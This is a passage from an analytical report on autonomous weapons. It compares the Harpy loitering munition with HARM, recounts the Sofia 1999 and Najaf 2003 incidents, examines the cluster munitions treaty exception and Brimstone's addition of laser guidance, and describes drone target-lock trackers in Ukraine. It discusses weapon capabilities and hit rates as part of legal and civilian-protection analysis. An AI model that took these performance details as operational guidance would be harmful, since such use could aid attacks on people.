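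A single launch decision can also apply to many searches. A battery has three trucks carrying 18 weapons each, so it can launch 54 Harpies in a coordinated attack. Defense Update reports that they can cover an area together without interfering with one another.

### Minutes against hours

Brookings, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, compares the Harpy with HARM. Both attack the radars of air-defence missiles, but they require very different things of the person who launches them.

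| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to impact or end of search | About 4.5 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Distance flown | About 55 miles | More than 300 miles |
| What the person knows beforehand | A radar that is emitting, or a place where one is expected | An area in which hostile radars may appear |
| Human recall after launch | None | None in the basic version |
| If the radar goes silent | The missile may miss | The weapon can resume its search |

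The figures vary by version and source. The U.S. Air Force gives HARM's range only as more than 30 miles, while the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* puts it at up to 150 kilometres, or about 93 miles, in pre-briefed mode. For the Harpy, Watts and Bode cite the maker's figures of 200 kilometres and nine hours, which probably describe a newer model. The Harpy's search lasts about 33 times as long as a HARM's flight if the lower endurance figure is used, and 120 times as long if it can search for nine hours.

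The extra time probably matters more than the extra distance. A crew that fires a HARM needs its picture of the battle to stay accurate for less than five minutes, too short a time for a truck-mounted radar to move far. In the Harpy's two and a half hours, the radar's crew can pack up, drive to a village and start transmitting again beside a clinic. Another army's radar can also arrive in the area. The Harpy's operator has to foresee such changes at launch or choose an area where they could not happen.

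The San Remo experts' reason for not banning fire-and-forget missiles was the missiles' speed. That reason fits HARM well but not the Harpy, which averages about 120 miles an hour on the Brookings figures. The Harpy's operator has plenty of time to reconsider after launch but no way to act on a change of mind. This was a design choice rather than a physical limit. According to Watts and Bode, IAI later developed a data link for the weapon so that someone could designate targets remotely.

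### What IAI claims and what others have recorded

IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". It also claims more than 40 years of operational experience and "unmatched mission success in combat", but names no battle, date or target. That would put the Harpy in operation by 1985. Watts and Bode can date the start of its development only to the 1980s, so the figure may well include years of design and testing.

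Watts and Bode's catalogue, which covers public sources up to January 2023, lists no combat use of the Harpy. Armies may still have used it, since they don't always announce which weapon destroyed a radar. But outsiders have no set of known attacks from which to judge how often the Harpy finds the right target.

The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a much better-documented record. Azerbaijan reportedly used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and against air defences in the 2020 war. An Armenian spokesman said that one hit a bus in 2016 and killed seven military volunteers. But the Harop carries cameras, and according to IAI, an operator picks the target from live video and can call off the attack. Some analysts quoted in the catalogue say that it can also home on radars without human help. Nobody outside the Azerbaijani forces can easily tell which method a particular attack used, so the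 Harop's successes are poor evidence for the Harpy's reliability.

HARM has been used far more, and still is. In May 2026 The Aviationist reported on an American F-16 with a HARM silhouette painted below its cockpit, and took the mark as a near-certain sign of a hit on an Iranian air-defence site. That is an inference, but air forces certainly fire these missiles in war. The public record also includes two well-known failures.

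### Sofia, 1999

On the evening of 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria, which was not at war. No one was hurt, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* reported that the house was empty. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* put the house three miles from the city centre and 40 miles from the Yugoslav border, while the Los Angeles Times put it 30 miles from the border.

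NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said a jet had fired the missile in self-defence after a Yugoslav ground radar locked on to the jet. The radar then switched off and the missile strayed. Analysts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times speculated that the Yugoslav crew might have deliberately provoked the shot near the border and then switched off, knowing the missile would fly on. They offered no evidence of intent, and a crew that only wanted to survive would also have switched off.

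The pilot's judgment seems to have been as well founded as a fire-and-forget weapon allows. There was one emitter, it was threatening the aircraft, and the flight would last minutes. The missile came down in another country because its target stopped emitting, not because it homed on the wrong radar. The direction of the shot and the nearness of the border therefore mattered more than the target profile. The pilot could have known about both before firing, though someone under threat from a missile has little time to think about them.

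The stray was one of several. Baroness Symons, a British minister, told Parliament in June that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria during the conflict, injuring no one, and that NATO had admitted five were its own (Hansard, 1999). Her answer does not specify how many were anti-radiation missiles. Bulgaria's president expressed "great concern" and its interior minister talked of suing the pilot over the damage, but the government still planned to ask parliament to grant NATO an air corridor. Bulgaria's complaint was about the violation of its territory, and neither news report records any objection to missiles that steer themselves.

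A later version of HARM, the AGM-88E, deals with part of this problem. NAVAIR, the US Navy command that buys its aircraft and missiles, says the AGM-88E has a "counter-shutdown capability" and lets the crew mark zones where the missile may strike and zones it must avoid. The zones work like the depth ceiling on the wartime Mark 24 torpedo.

### Najaf, 2003

The second incident involved a radar that was working normally. On 24 March 2003, early in the American-led invasion of Iraq, the radar of a US Patriot air-defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US F-16. The pilot fired a HARM at it. According to Fox News, US Central Command said the missile damaged the radar and caused no American casualties. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), which relays a Washington Post report, says the missile destroyed the radar dish.

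The pilot had good reason to be afraid, because a day earlier another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. A Central Command spokesman said everyone involved in the F-16 incident had "executed according to their training", and the command opened an investigation into its procedures.

The missile worked as intended and hit the radar that was threatening the aircraft. The radar and its crew also matched what a target profile would describe, a military radar tracking an aircraft in a war zone. The target was wrong only because it belonged to the pilot's own side. Neither account explains whether the F-16's equipment had identified the signal as a Patriot's. Even if it had, a pilot who believed a Patriot was about to fire might have shot anyway.

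### What the signal leaves out

It is often impossible to tell who owns a radar from its signal, because armies buy the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine have both used Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems in their war, so a weapon that recognises the type of radar can't always distinguish one side's from the other's. The operator has to work out ownership from the radar's position and the known locations of friendly units. An operator firing a HARM at a particular emitter can check one position, but one launching a Harpy has to be sure that, for hours, no friendly or neutral radar of a listed type will switch on anywhere in the patrol area.

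The signal also carries no information about what is near the antenna. A radar matches the same profile whether it is in an empty desert or on the roof of an apartment building. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists HARM with a 66-kilogram warhead containing 25,000 steel fragments, which could kill people well beyond the dish. The Harpy can't judge whether such harm is proportionate, so a person has to judge that before launch, for every place in the area where a radar might be.

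Some radars have both military and civilian uses. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Air Force share long-range radars for air traffic control and air defense. An enemy might lawfully attack such a radar, but would first have to consider the danger to air traffic. The Harpy's library can leave out purely civilian types of radar, but it can't separate the civilian and military uses of a single radar.

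Another gap is that the weapon cannot detect whether a war is on. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys uses the Harpy to explain what an autonomous weapon is, then asks how such weapons would behave in a crisis before anyone has attacked. Leys quotes Scharre's warning that one might strike an otherwise legitimate target when its operator did not want a fight. Radars also track foreign aircraft in peacetime, and their emissions may be the same during a ceasefire as in war. Without a communications link, a Harpy already on patrol when leaders agree to a truce would keep searching for radars.

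A careful operator can make up for many of these gaps by picking a patrol area with no friendly radars and few civilians, restricting the library to fire-control radars and keeping the mission short. But this takes more knowledge than a pilot needs to fire at one emitter, because the operator has to know about a whole area and everything likely to enter it rather than a single place.

### Is the Harpy already an autonomous weapon?

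Under the usual definition, the Harpy is fairly plainly an autonomous weapon, because it selects its own targets. Many writers on the subject in the early 2010s nevertheless assumed that no such weapon existed. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which called for a ban in 2012, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet". *Out of the loop* (2013), by the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, opposed a ban as premature because none had gone beyond the design stage.

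Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, quotes both and argues that both were wrong. Crootof's test is whether a human has to take a positive step before the weapon uses force against a specific target. Nobody takes that step with a Harpy, because the person who launches it doesn't know which radars it will attack, only that they will fit its programmed parameters. Crootof therefore counts the Harpy as autonomous, along with sea mines that release a homing torpedo.

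Scharre took the same view of the Harpy in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), a post for the think tank CNAS, calling it a "notable exception" to the rule that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In a later essay, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre counts the Harpy as fully autonomous, but not the defensive guns that more than 30 countries use against incoming rockets and missiles, because people supervise those guns and can step in. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the Harpy and one of those guns, the American Phalanx, as similar systems, then examines how the legal work of targeting is divided between operator and machine.

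The simplicity of the Harpy's software doesn't change what the operator knows at launch. A person who launches a Harpy has approved a category of target whether the weapon uses a short list or a large neural network, and the legal difficulty about "specific" military objectives is the same. The simplicity could be a reason not to call the Harpy autonomous. It matches a signal against a list, and Brookings compares it to an airborne mine. Crootof's own scheme has a separate class of "automated" weapons, which respond predictably and make no choices, and the Harpy doesn't qualify as autonomous if the word implies something like understanding.

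Crootof builds on this label to argue that if armed forces already use autonomous weapons lawfully and with little criticism, such weapons can't be unlawful as a class, and states are unlikely to give them up. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, similarly cites a newer model, the Harpy NG, to argue that states have not accepted a legal duty to involve humans in selecting targets. The passage Jensen quotes says that only Israel employs loitering munitions, which was wrong by 2020, though correcting it would help Jensen's argument.

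Crootof's narrow conclusion holds. One lawful use is enough to show that a kind of weapon is not unlawful in every use, and using a Harpy against enemy missile batteries in an uninhabited desert would probably qualify. But the argument moves from "in service" to "lawfully employed" with little support. States have bought the Harpy, but the public evidence of what it has attacked is too thin to show how many attacks there were, let alone that they complied with the law. The Harpy also seeks one of the easiest military targets to recognise, so its acceptance is weak support for a weapon that has to identify a pickup truck.

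### Buyers and copies

Watts and Bode list five users of the Harpy: Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Scharre wrote in 2018 that five countries had bought it, a count that may include Israel, and that China had reportedly reverse-engineered its own version. In October 2005, a Harpy derivative was among the finalists in a British programme to demonstrate a loitering munition, according to Defense Update.

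Taiwan has developed the Chien Hsiang, which one defence website calls a near-copy of the Harpy. Officials at the state institute that makes it told reporters the resemblance was coincidental. Like the Harpy, the Chien Hsiang can reportedly break off an attack and circle if the radar goes silent. Watts and Bode report a planned production run of 104 and a range of 1,000 kilometres, five times the range they give for the Harpy.

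No government seems to have challenged any of these weapons as unlawful in themselves. The one serious diplomatic dispute over the Harpy arose after China sent its Harpies back to Israel for an upgrade in about 2004. The Pentagon accused Israel of breaching its agreements with the United States by helping to modernise Chinese weapons. The United States, which was itself firing HARMs at radars, objected to China owning the improved weapon.

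The lack of legal protest is evidence that governments can tolerate a weapon that chooses which radar to attack. The evidence would be stronger if many of them had built one. Scharre asked in 2014 why they had not, since the technology was decades old and not especially sophisticated. Commanders may have disliked sending out an expensive weapon they could not recall, or they may have had other ways to deal with radars.

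Since then loitering munitions have spread quickly, but mostly for use against other targets. Of the 24 in Watts and Bode's catalogue, only three are anti-radiation weapons, while eight are for use against armour and 13 against people. IAI adapted to this change with the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, which it unveiled in 2019 with both a radar-seeking sensor and cameras. According to the catalogue, the Mini Harpy can attack by itself when homing on a radar, but an operator guides it by video against a target that emits nothing. IAI's current page for a munition with the same two types of sensor lists human control and full autonomy as options, without tying either to a kind of target.

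## How were self-guided anti-armour weapons accepted on land?

A tank can fight without transmitting anything as distinctive as a radar's signal, so a seeker has to find it by its heat, shape or radar reflection. Trucks, buses and bulldozers also have hot engines and steel bodies. They are common wherever people live, and civilians drive most of them. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. Tanks are just as clearly military, but they also drive through villages, where civilians may be present.

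*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that in a war between regular armies, distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets is less of a problem than it looks. If the aim is to destroy equipment, the task is often "a simple object recognition exercise". The article accepts that an anti-tank weapon might attack civilian construction vehicles by mistake, but treats this as a reason to limit where armies may use the weapon, not to condemn it. The person firing must then know which civilian vehicles the sensor could confuse with tanks, and whether any are in the area.

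### Munitions that scan a patch of ground

A sensor-fuzed munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases several small warheads, or submunitions, each with its own sensor. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how they work. The carrier opens above the target area, and parachutes or small wings steady each submunition as it falls and spins. Its sensor sweeps the ground in a narrowing spiral. Most types detect heat, and some add radar or a laser that measures an object's dimensions. If the readings match the target profile, the submunition fires a slug of metal down at the vehicle's thin top armour; otherwise it destroys itself.

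Unlike a homing torpedo, the submunition doesn't steer towards its target, so it can attack only what lies beneath it, which keeps the acquisition basket small. BONUS, a Swedish and French artillery shell with two submunitions, searches 32,000 square metres, or four to five football pitches, in less than four seconds. Its German counterpart, SMArt 155, searches 35,000 square metres. Little can change on the ground in four seconds, but the gunner also has to allow for the shell's flight time and the age of the report that prompted the shot.

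Target recognition is the weaker part. BONUS rejects objects that are too high, too low or too wide, or whose heat doesn't match the target profile. These checks probably exclude a house more reliably than a lorry about the size of an armoured vehicle. Jenzen-Jones reports that recent models are better at telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but that older models still in service have only a limited ability to do so.

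American forces used two of these weapons in Iraq in 2003. During the advance on Kirkuk, an air controller called for 16 air-dropped CBU-105s against vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. The controller later said they had destroyed more than the same number of ordinary bombs could have. Army gunners also fired 108 SADARM shells, which work much like BONUS, and destroyed 48 vehicles. Each shell carries two submunitions, so fewer than one in four submunitions destroyed a vehicle.

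These results show that the weapons could destroy armour, but not how often they hit the wrong vehicle, because neither account counts civilian losses. The controller's praise comes from material published by the CBU-105's manufacturer. That material includes a claim that no warheads failed to explode, which Jenzen-Jones says evidence from real use contradicts. A ridge held by enemy troops is also one of the easier places on land to use such a weapon.

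### Five conditions in the cluster munitions treaty

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but Article 2(2)(c) leaves a munition outside the ban if it meets five conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each "is designed to detect and engage a single target object".
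4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down and leaves it inert.

Jenzen-Jones's assessment of five weapons shows that the third condition, which requires a munition to find its own target to qualify for the treaty's exception, does little to separate permitted weapons from banned ones. The condition therefore seems to help the argument from precedent less than governments' agreement to it would suggest.

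| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Designed to detect and engage a single target | Under the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes | Outside the ban |
| BONUS (Sweden and France) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes | Outside the ban |
| SADARM (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes | Outside the ban |
| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes | Banned |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes | Banned |

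All five weapons find their own targets, and their legal status under the Convention depends on the number and weight of their submunitions. As Jenzen-Jones notes, the Convention would ban a bomb containing ten BONUS submunitions but does not ban a rocket carrying five of the Russian ones. The CBU-105 is the most accurately delivered weapon in the table, but the Convention bans it and permits the three unguided shells. The Convention binds only states that join it, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

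The exception also puts no limit on how much ground a sensor may search. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie 2009), a history of the treaty, describes a French artillery shell that spread 63 bomblets over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres. France withdrew it in connection with the signing of the Convention. BONUS searches roughly twice as much ground but stays legal because it fires at no more than two objects. The drafters were restricting the area that explosions cover rather than the area a sensor searches.

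### What the delegates argued about

The negotiating record supports this reading. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) covers the afternoon of 26 May 2008, when more than 40 governments spoke, most of them about the exception. Spain named two sources of harm to civilians, munitions that explode by accident after the fighting and munitions that strike an area indiscriminately. Britain cited the ICRC president's view that the main problems were inaccuracy, unreliability and use in massive numbers. Germany said the aim was to ban munitions for attacking areas and allow those for attacking "point targets".

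None of the recorded speakers asked whether a machine should be selecting targets. The phrase "single target object" seems to have come from an effort to clarify the term "point target", which Morocco considered too vague. Lieutenant Colonel Jim Burke, who led the talks on definitions, suggested either adding "on a single object" to a NATO definition or rewording the condition itself. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2008), an alliance of campaign groups, described the draft as having four conditions, all needed to prevent the effects of cluster munitions. Norway proposed a minimum weight, which became the fifth. The ICRC supported it because it would stop states from getting round the limit on numbers.

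Many governments wanted no exception at all. Venezuela objected that there was no proof that meeting every condition would keep a munition from being indiscriminate, and Austria said the criteria were abstract and did not account for the effects of future weapons. These objections could apply to a sensor that mistakes a bus for a tank, but both countries based them on harm rather than on who or what chooses the target.

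The summary suggests that the exception was a by-product of a treaty about scattered and unexploded bomblets, but a summary of one session can't establish what every government thought, especially as much of the bargaining took place in informal meetings. The exception still has some value as a precedent. France and Sweden knew how BONUS worked, Germany knew how SMArt 155 worked, and a conference devoted to protecting civilians left both weapons legal. That is evidence that governments could tolerate a machine choosing among vehicles in a small area for a few seconds, but not that they approved of the practice in general. The ordinary rules on attacks still apply to every exempt shell.

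### A missile built to search for tanks

The history of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, better shows when a government considers judgment at launch good enough, because the Royal Air Force (RAF) changed the weapon after taking it to war. Think Defence, a British defence website, traces it to an early-1980s requirement for a weapon against Soviet armour. The RAF expected to face a much larger force and to have no time to replace lost aircraft or crews, so it wanted pilots to be able to fire from a distance and turn away at once. Brimstone won the contract in 1996 largely because it protected pilots in this way, and it entered service on 31 March 2005.

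*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, describes the original missile as "autonomous / fire and forget". The crew enters a target position and sets where the missile should start searching, where it should stop and where it should destroy itself if it finds nothing. Within those limits, its radar compares what it detects with a library of targets. According to Think Defence, setting where the search starts lets the missile pass safely over friendly troops.

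A crew can also fire several missiles at once. Against a column, three or six missiles each attack a different vehicle, selected by its place in the line. Against an area, up to 12 missiles each search a different part of it. The crew picks the column or the area, but nobody picks a vehicle for each missile.

Mulholland reports that 21 of the 22 missiles fired in the RAF's evaluation trials hit. Think Defence reports 30 hits out of 31 in tests in California in October 2005, against targets that included tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers. These high hit rates show how well the missile hits vehicles on a test range, but not how often it would ignore a civilian truck.

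### Why the RAF added a laser

By the time Brimstone was ready, British aircraft were fighting insurgents rather than tank armies. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* reports that new rules of engagement made the self-guided missile "unusable". Its radar could not easily distinguish a school bus full of children from a pickup truck full of insurgents, and the rules required a person to watch the attack until impact.

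The solution was laser guidance. A person in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile homes on the reflected light. That person can move the beam away if a civilian appears, and so can exercise judgment almost until impact. The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, kept the radar, which can help the missile follow a fast vehicle that a person has marked. According to Think Defence, the change cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

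Iraq was part of the reason for the change from the start, though accounts often mention only Afghanistan. The Ministry of Defence issued the development contract on 10 August 2007. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the work would support Tornado jets in Iraq and, from early 2009, in Afghanistan. The CSIS, an American think tank, says the new missile was first carried on an operational flight over Iraq on 18 December 2008 and first fired in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009.

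The official explanations at the time were vague. FlightGlobal quotes the head of the RAF, Glenn Torpy, as saying the change would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The ministry said it would make existing weapons "more suitable for the environment they're operating in". Neither statement mentions rules of engagement. Those rules are confidential, as Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) notes, so outsiders can't check their wording. (Article 36 is a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons reviews.)

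The explanation based on rules of engagement therefore comes mainly from the trade press and the missile's manufacturer, MBDA, whose data sheet (2018) lists operator control as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The RAF also had a practical reason for operator control. It needed a small missile that could hit buildings and other unarmoured targets, and a person can use a laser to pick out things that a radar library cannot usefully describe.

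It probably also mattered that insurgents had little that could threaten a fast jet at height. The original missile let crews turn away immediately because Soviet air defences would have made staying deadly. Over Afghanistan, a crew could usually stay safely and keep a laser on the target.

### Sebha, 2011

The RAF eventually used the self-guided mode in combat. The UK government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* reports that on 15 September 2011 Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones at armoured vehicles near the town of Sebha, with radar guiding each missile to a separate target. It was the first such salvo in combat. Until then, crews in Libya and Afghanistan had fired the missiles one at a time with laser guidance. In one such strike two months earlier, a missile destroyed a tank hidden in a town alleyway without damaging the surrounding buildings, according to Think Defence.

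The government explained the change by saying that NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles. People had already identified the group that the crews were attacking, and the missiles only had to allocate the vehicles among themselves. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning, and the ministry thought the missiles had probably hit more. CSIS notes that nobody reported harm to civilians, which is weaker evidence than an investigation that found none. The area was not empty, since the attack followed reports that the troops at Sebha were shelling civilians.

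Britain went back to tighter control in its next air campaign. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, the rules over Iraq and Syria required visual identification of the target and lock-on before launch, so crews could not let the missile search for a target. But Britain never gave up Brimstone's self-guided mode, and MBDA's data sheet (2025) still lists it. In October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said clearances were in place to use the latest Brimstone on the Protector, a remotely piloted aircraft.

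The Brimstone case shows that the British government could regard a missile as lawful in general and still judge it unfit for a particular setting. The decision depended on whether people knew enough before launch about what the radar would find. The case doesn't show that Britain thought a self-guided attack in Afghanistan would have been illegal, because rules of engagement can be stricter than the law.

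British military doctrine from 2011, which Article 36 quotes, makes the same distinction for future weapons. According to the doctrine, experience with Brimstone and the ALARM anti-radiation missile would have "direct read-across" to autonomous weapons in places with little clutter and easily distinguished targets, but would be "unlikely to be of much help" for uncrewed systems on long missions over crowded cities and coasts.

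## Does human judgment still end at lock-on for drones in Ukraine?

British crews over Afghanistan could move the laser guiding a Brimstone missile off its target until almost the moment of impact. Pilots of small drones in Ukraine often can't redirect a strike that late, because their radio link tends to fail just before impact. Russia and Ukraine have both responded by letting software steer the last part of the flight towards a target the pilot has already marked. Russia now also appears to use drones that select their own targets, and Ukraine is testing some.

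### Why the link fails near the target

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jamming disrupts this control, as Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, explains in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. A drone attacking a protected tank flies towards the jammer and usually away from its own pilot, so the link weakens as the drone nears the tank, when steering matters most.

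Hills and buildings also block signals, and Ukraine's own jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the truck used to be.

Instead of relying on a tracker, some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so their pilots can keep control until impact. But the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance, as Bondar notes in a second report, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). Armies that choose a tracker over a cable therefore give up human control in the last seconds partly to gain range and explosive power.

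### From finding a target to holding the mark

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9, a Ukrainian system, was among the most widely used. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches for a target and examines it in an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen. Once satisfied, the pilot activates the lock, and the drone dives at the selected point without further input. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, such as steering towards thinner armour.

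A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, works much the same way. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the truck on the screen, and the software takes over, with one program tracking the truck and another flying the drone.

The farther from the target the drone locks on, the longer it then flies alone. According to CSIS, the lock-on distance had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two in ideal conditions. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that sells a similar kit, claims its product can lock on at one kilometre and operate by itself for up to three kilometres. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes drones on both sides completing the "final lethal seconds" of an attack alone. At 100 km/h, a modest speed for chasing vehicles, a drone would cover 300 metres in about 11 seconds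 and one kilometre in 36. Three kilometres would take nearly two minutes, long enough for someone to walk into view.

### Hit rates and costs

Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. The CSIS report gives a rate of 70 to 80 per cent when guidance is automatic in the last stretch of flight. Kirichenko (2025), writing for a US Army War College site, reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. Kirichenko's higher baseline may describe better pilots.

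Neither figure comes from a published trial. Several of Bondar's interviewees, from different military organisations and companies, confirmed the CSIS numbers, but the companies sell the modules and the units want more of them. "Hit" is also a loose term, since operators expect the drone to land within a reasonable radius of the target, not at an exact point. Most importantly, the rates measure how often the drone reached what the pilot had marked, not whether the pilot had marked the right thing.

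The Fourth Law's guidance module cost around $50 to $100, according to CSIS, which interviewed the company's founder. Bondar reports that units with automatic guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The commercial case is strong even if the true gain is much smaller. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. By August 2026, a large share of modern Ukrainian drones had target lock, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator. His account appears in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on a Business Insider article.

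Russia has made automatic guidance routine with the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version now has it. The drone reportedly cost about $300 at first and now costs about $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, Russia's best-known loitering munition. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025. Bondar's report relies on official documents, Russian media, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Russian developers have reason to exaggerate their success, and Ukrainian soldiers may have reason to stress the threat, so these numbers are best treated as rough.

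### Finding the way and choosing the target

News reports call a drone "autonomous" if it can either navigate without help or choose what to attack. Only the second ability affects whether a person or the drone selected the target.

The Russian Geran drones, derived from the Iranian Shahed, mostly illustrate the first. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that they can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. American Tomahawk missiles used a version of this technique in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. A person still chooses a fixed location before launch, and the pictures only help the drone get there.

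Drones in Ukraine differ in which part of the flight is automated. CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone can fly parts of its route by itself, on missions of over 1,250 kilometres that analysts plan minute by minute in a 15-to-20-page document. A person still does most of the steering on the final approach. When an FPV drone has a tracker, a person flies it most of the way and software steers the final approach.

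Wreckage can mislead for the same reason. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses to find targets for other weapons, carries the same kind of computer. Finding one in a missile shows that the missile could process images on board, but not whether it used them to navigate or to pick a target, which depends on the software.

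Headlines overstate the evidence that Gerans choose targets. Bondar's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* reports that Ukrainian military sources told Western media in December 2024 that Russia had begun adding AI to Shahed-type drones. A news report, *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), says that most Shaheds fly preprogrammed routes but that some Geran-2s carry computers that can recognise targets and switch between them. No well-documented attack yet shows a Geran doing this.

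### Four steps of delegation

Target choice can pass from the pilot to the drone in four steps, and with each step the pilot knows less about what the drone will hit.

| Step | What the person has chosen | Ukraine, late 2026 | Russia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a mark | One object, seen on video | Widespread | Widespread on the Molniya; available on the Lancet |
| Finding a lost object again | One object, but not the drone's second match | No clear public evidence | Possible on some Gerans, unconfirmed |
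| Picking an object near a chosen point | A place and a type of object | In tests | Probably in use, on some Molniyas |
| Searching an area | An area, perhaps with a list of types | One known test that killed people | Probably in use, on the V2U |

### Holding a mark

A drone that only keeps tracking a target its pilot has marked fits the precedent of earlier homing weapons well. The pilot has looked at the target on video, perhaps half a minute before impact, and so has more recent and better evidence than the crew that dropped a Mark 24 torpedo had.

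The picture may be poor, however. CSIS found that many FPV drones still used low-resolution analogue video because it was cheap and reliable. The tracker may also have little information about what it is following. According to CSIS, the Molniya's software locks onto a moving patch that contrasts with its surroundings and does not classify it as a tank or anything else. If two vehicles cross, such a tracker could switch to the wrong one. One advantage of this simplicity is that the tracker can't replace the pilot's chosen target with one it ranks higher.

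VGI-9's pilot can make corrections only while the link works, and the lock is most useful when the link is lost. If a civilian then walks up to the truck during the dive, nobody can act on the duty to cancel the attack. Jamming would remove that chance even without a tracker, but the drone would probably miss. With a tracker, it carries on and will likely strike, as the software is designed to make it do. This may add no risk to civilians on an empty stretch of front, but in a town much more depends on the pilot's last look at the surroundings.

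The Lancet is often described as more independent than this, but the evidence is mixed. According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone usually finds possible targets, and a ground station selects one and sends its position and picture to the Lancet. One operator said in an interview that a feature called "Ira" can take over in the final approach. The maker, ZALA Aero, says Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which might suggest capable software, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike thought the flight path looked more like human steering.

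### Finding a lost object again

Targets drive behind trees and buildings, and smoke hides them. When a tracker loses its target, it can either stop tracking or search for the target again.

Finding a lost target again requires a judgment that the pilot never made. Software that follows contrast cannot tell whether the patch that reappears is the same vehicle. Software that recognises trucks can tell that it has found a truck, but it may not be the one the pilot marked. The mistake would hardly matter in a military convoy, but on a road that soldiers share with civilians, the wrong truck might belong to a farmer.

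The pilot's decision therefore covers the second match only if nothing similar is close by. The same condition applied to missiles that locked on after launch. CSIS's 2025 report describes how VGI-9 and The Fourth Law's module track a target continuously, but not what happens after a lock breaks. A software update could add the ability to search again without visibly changing the drone.

### Picking an object near a chosen point

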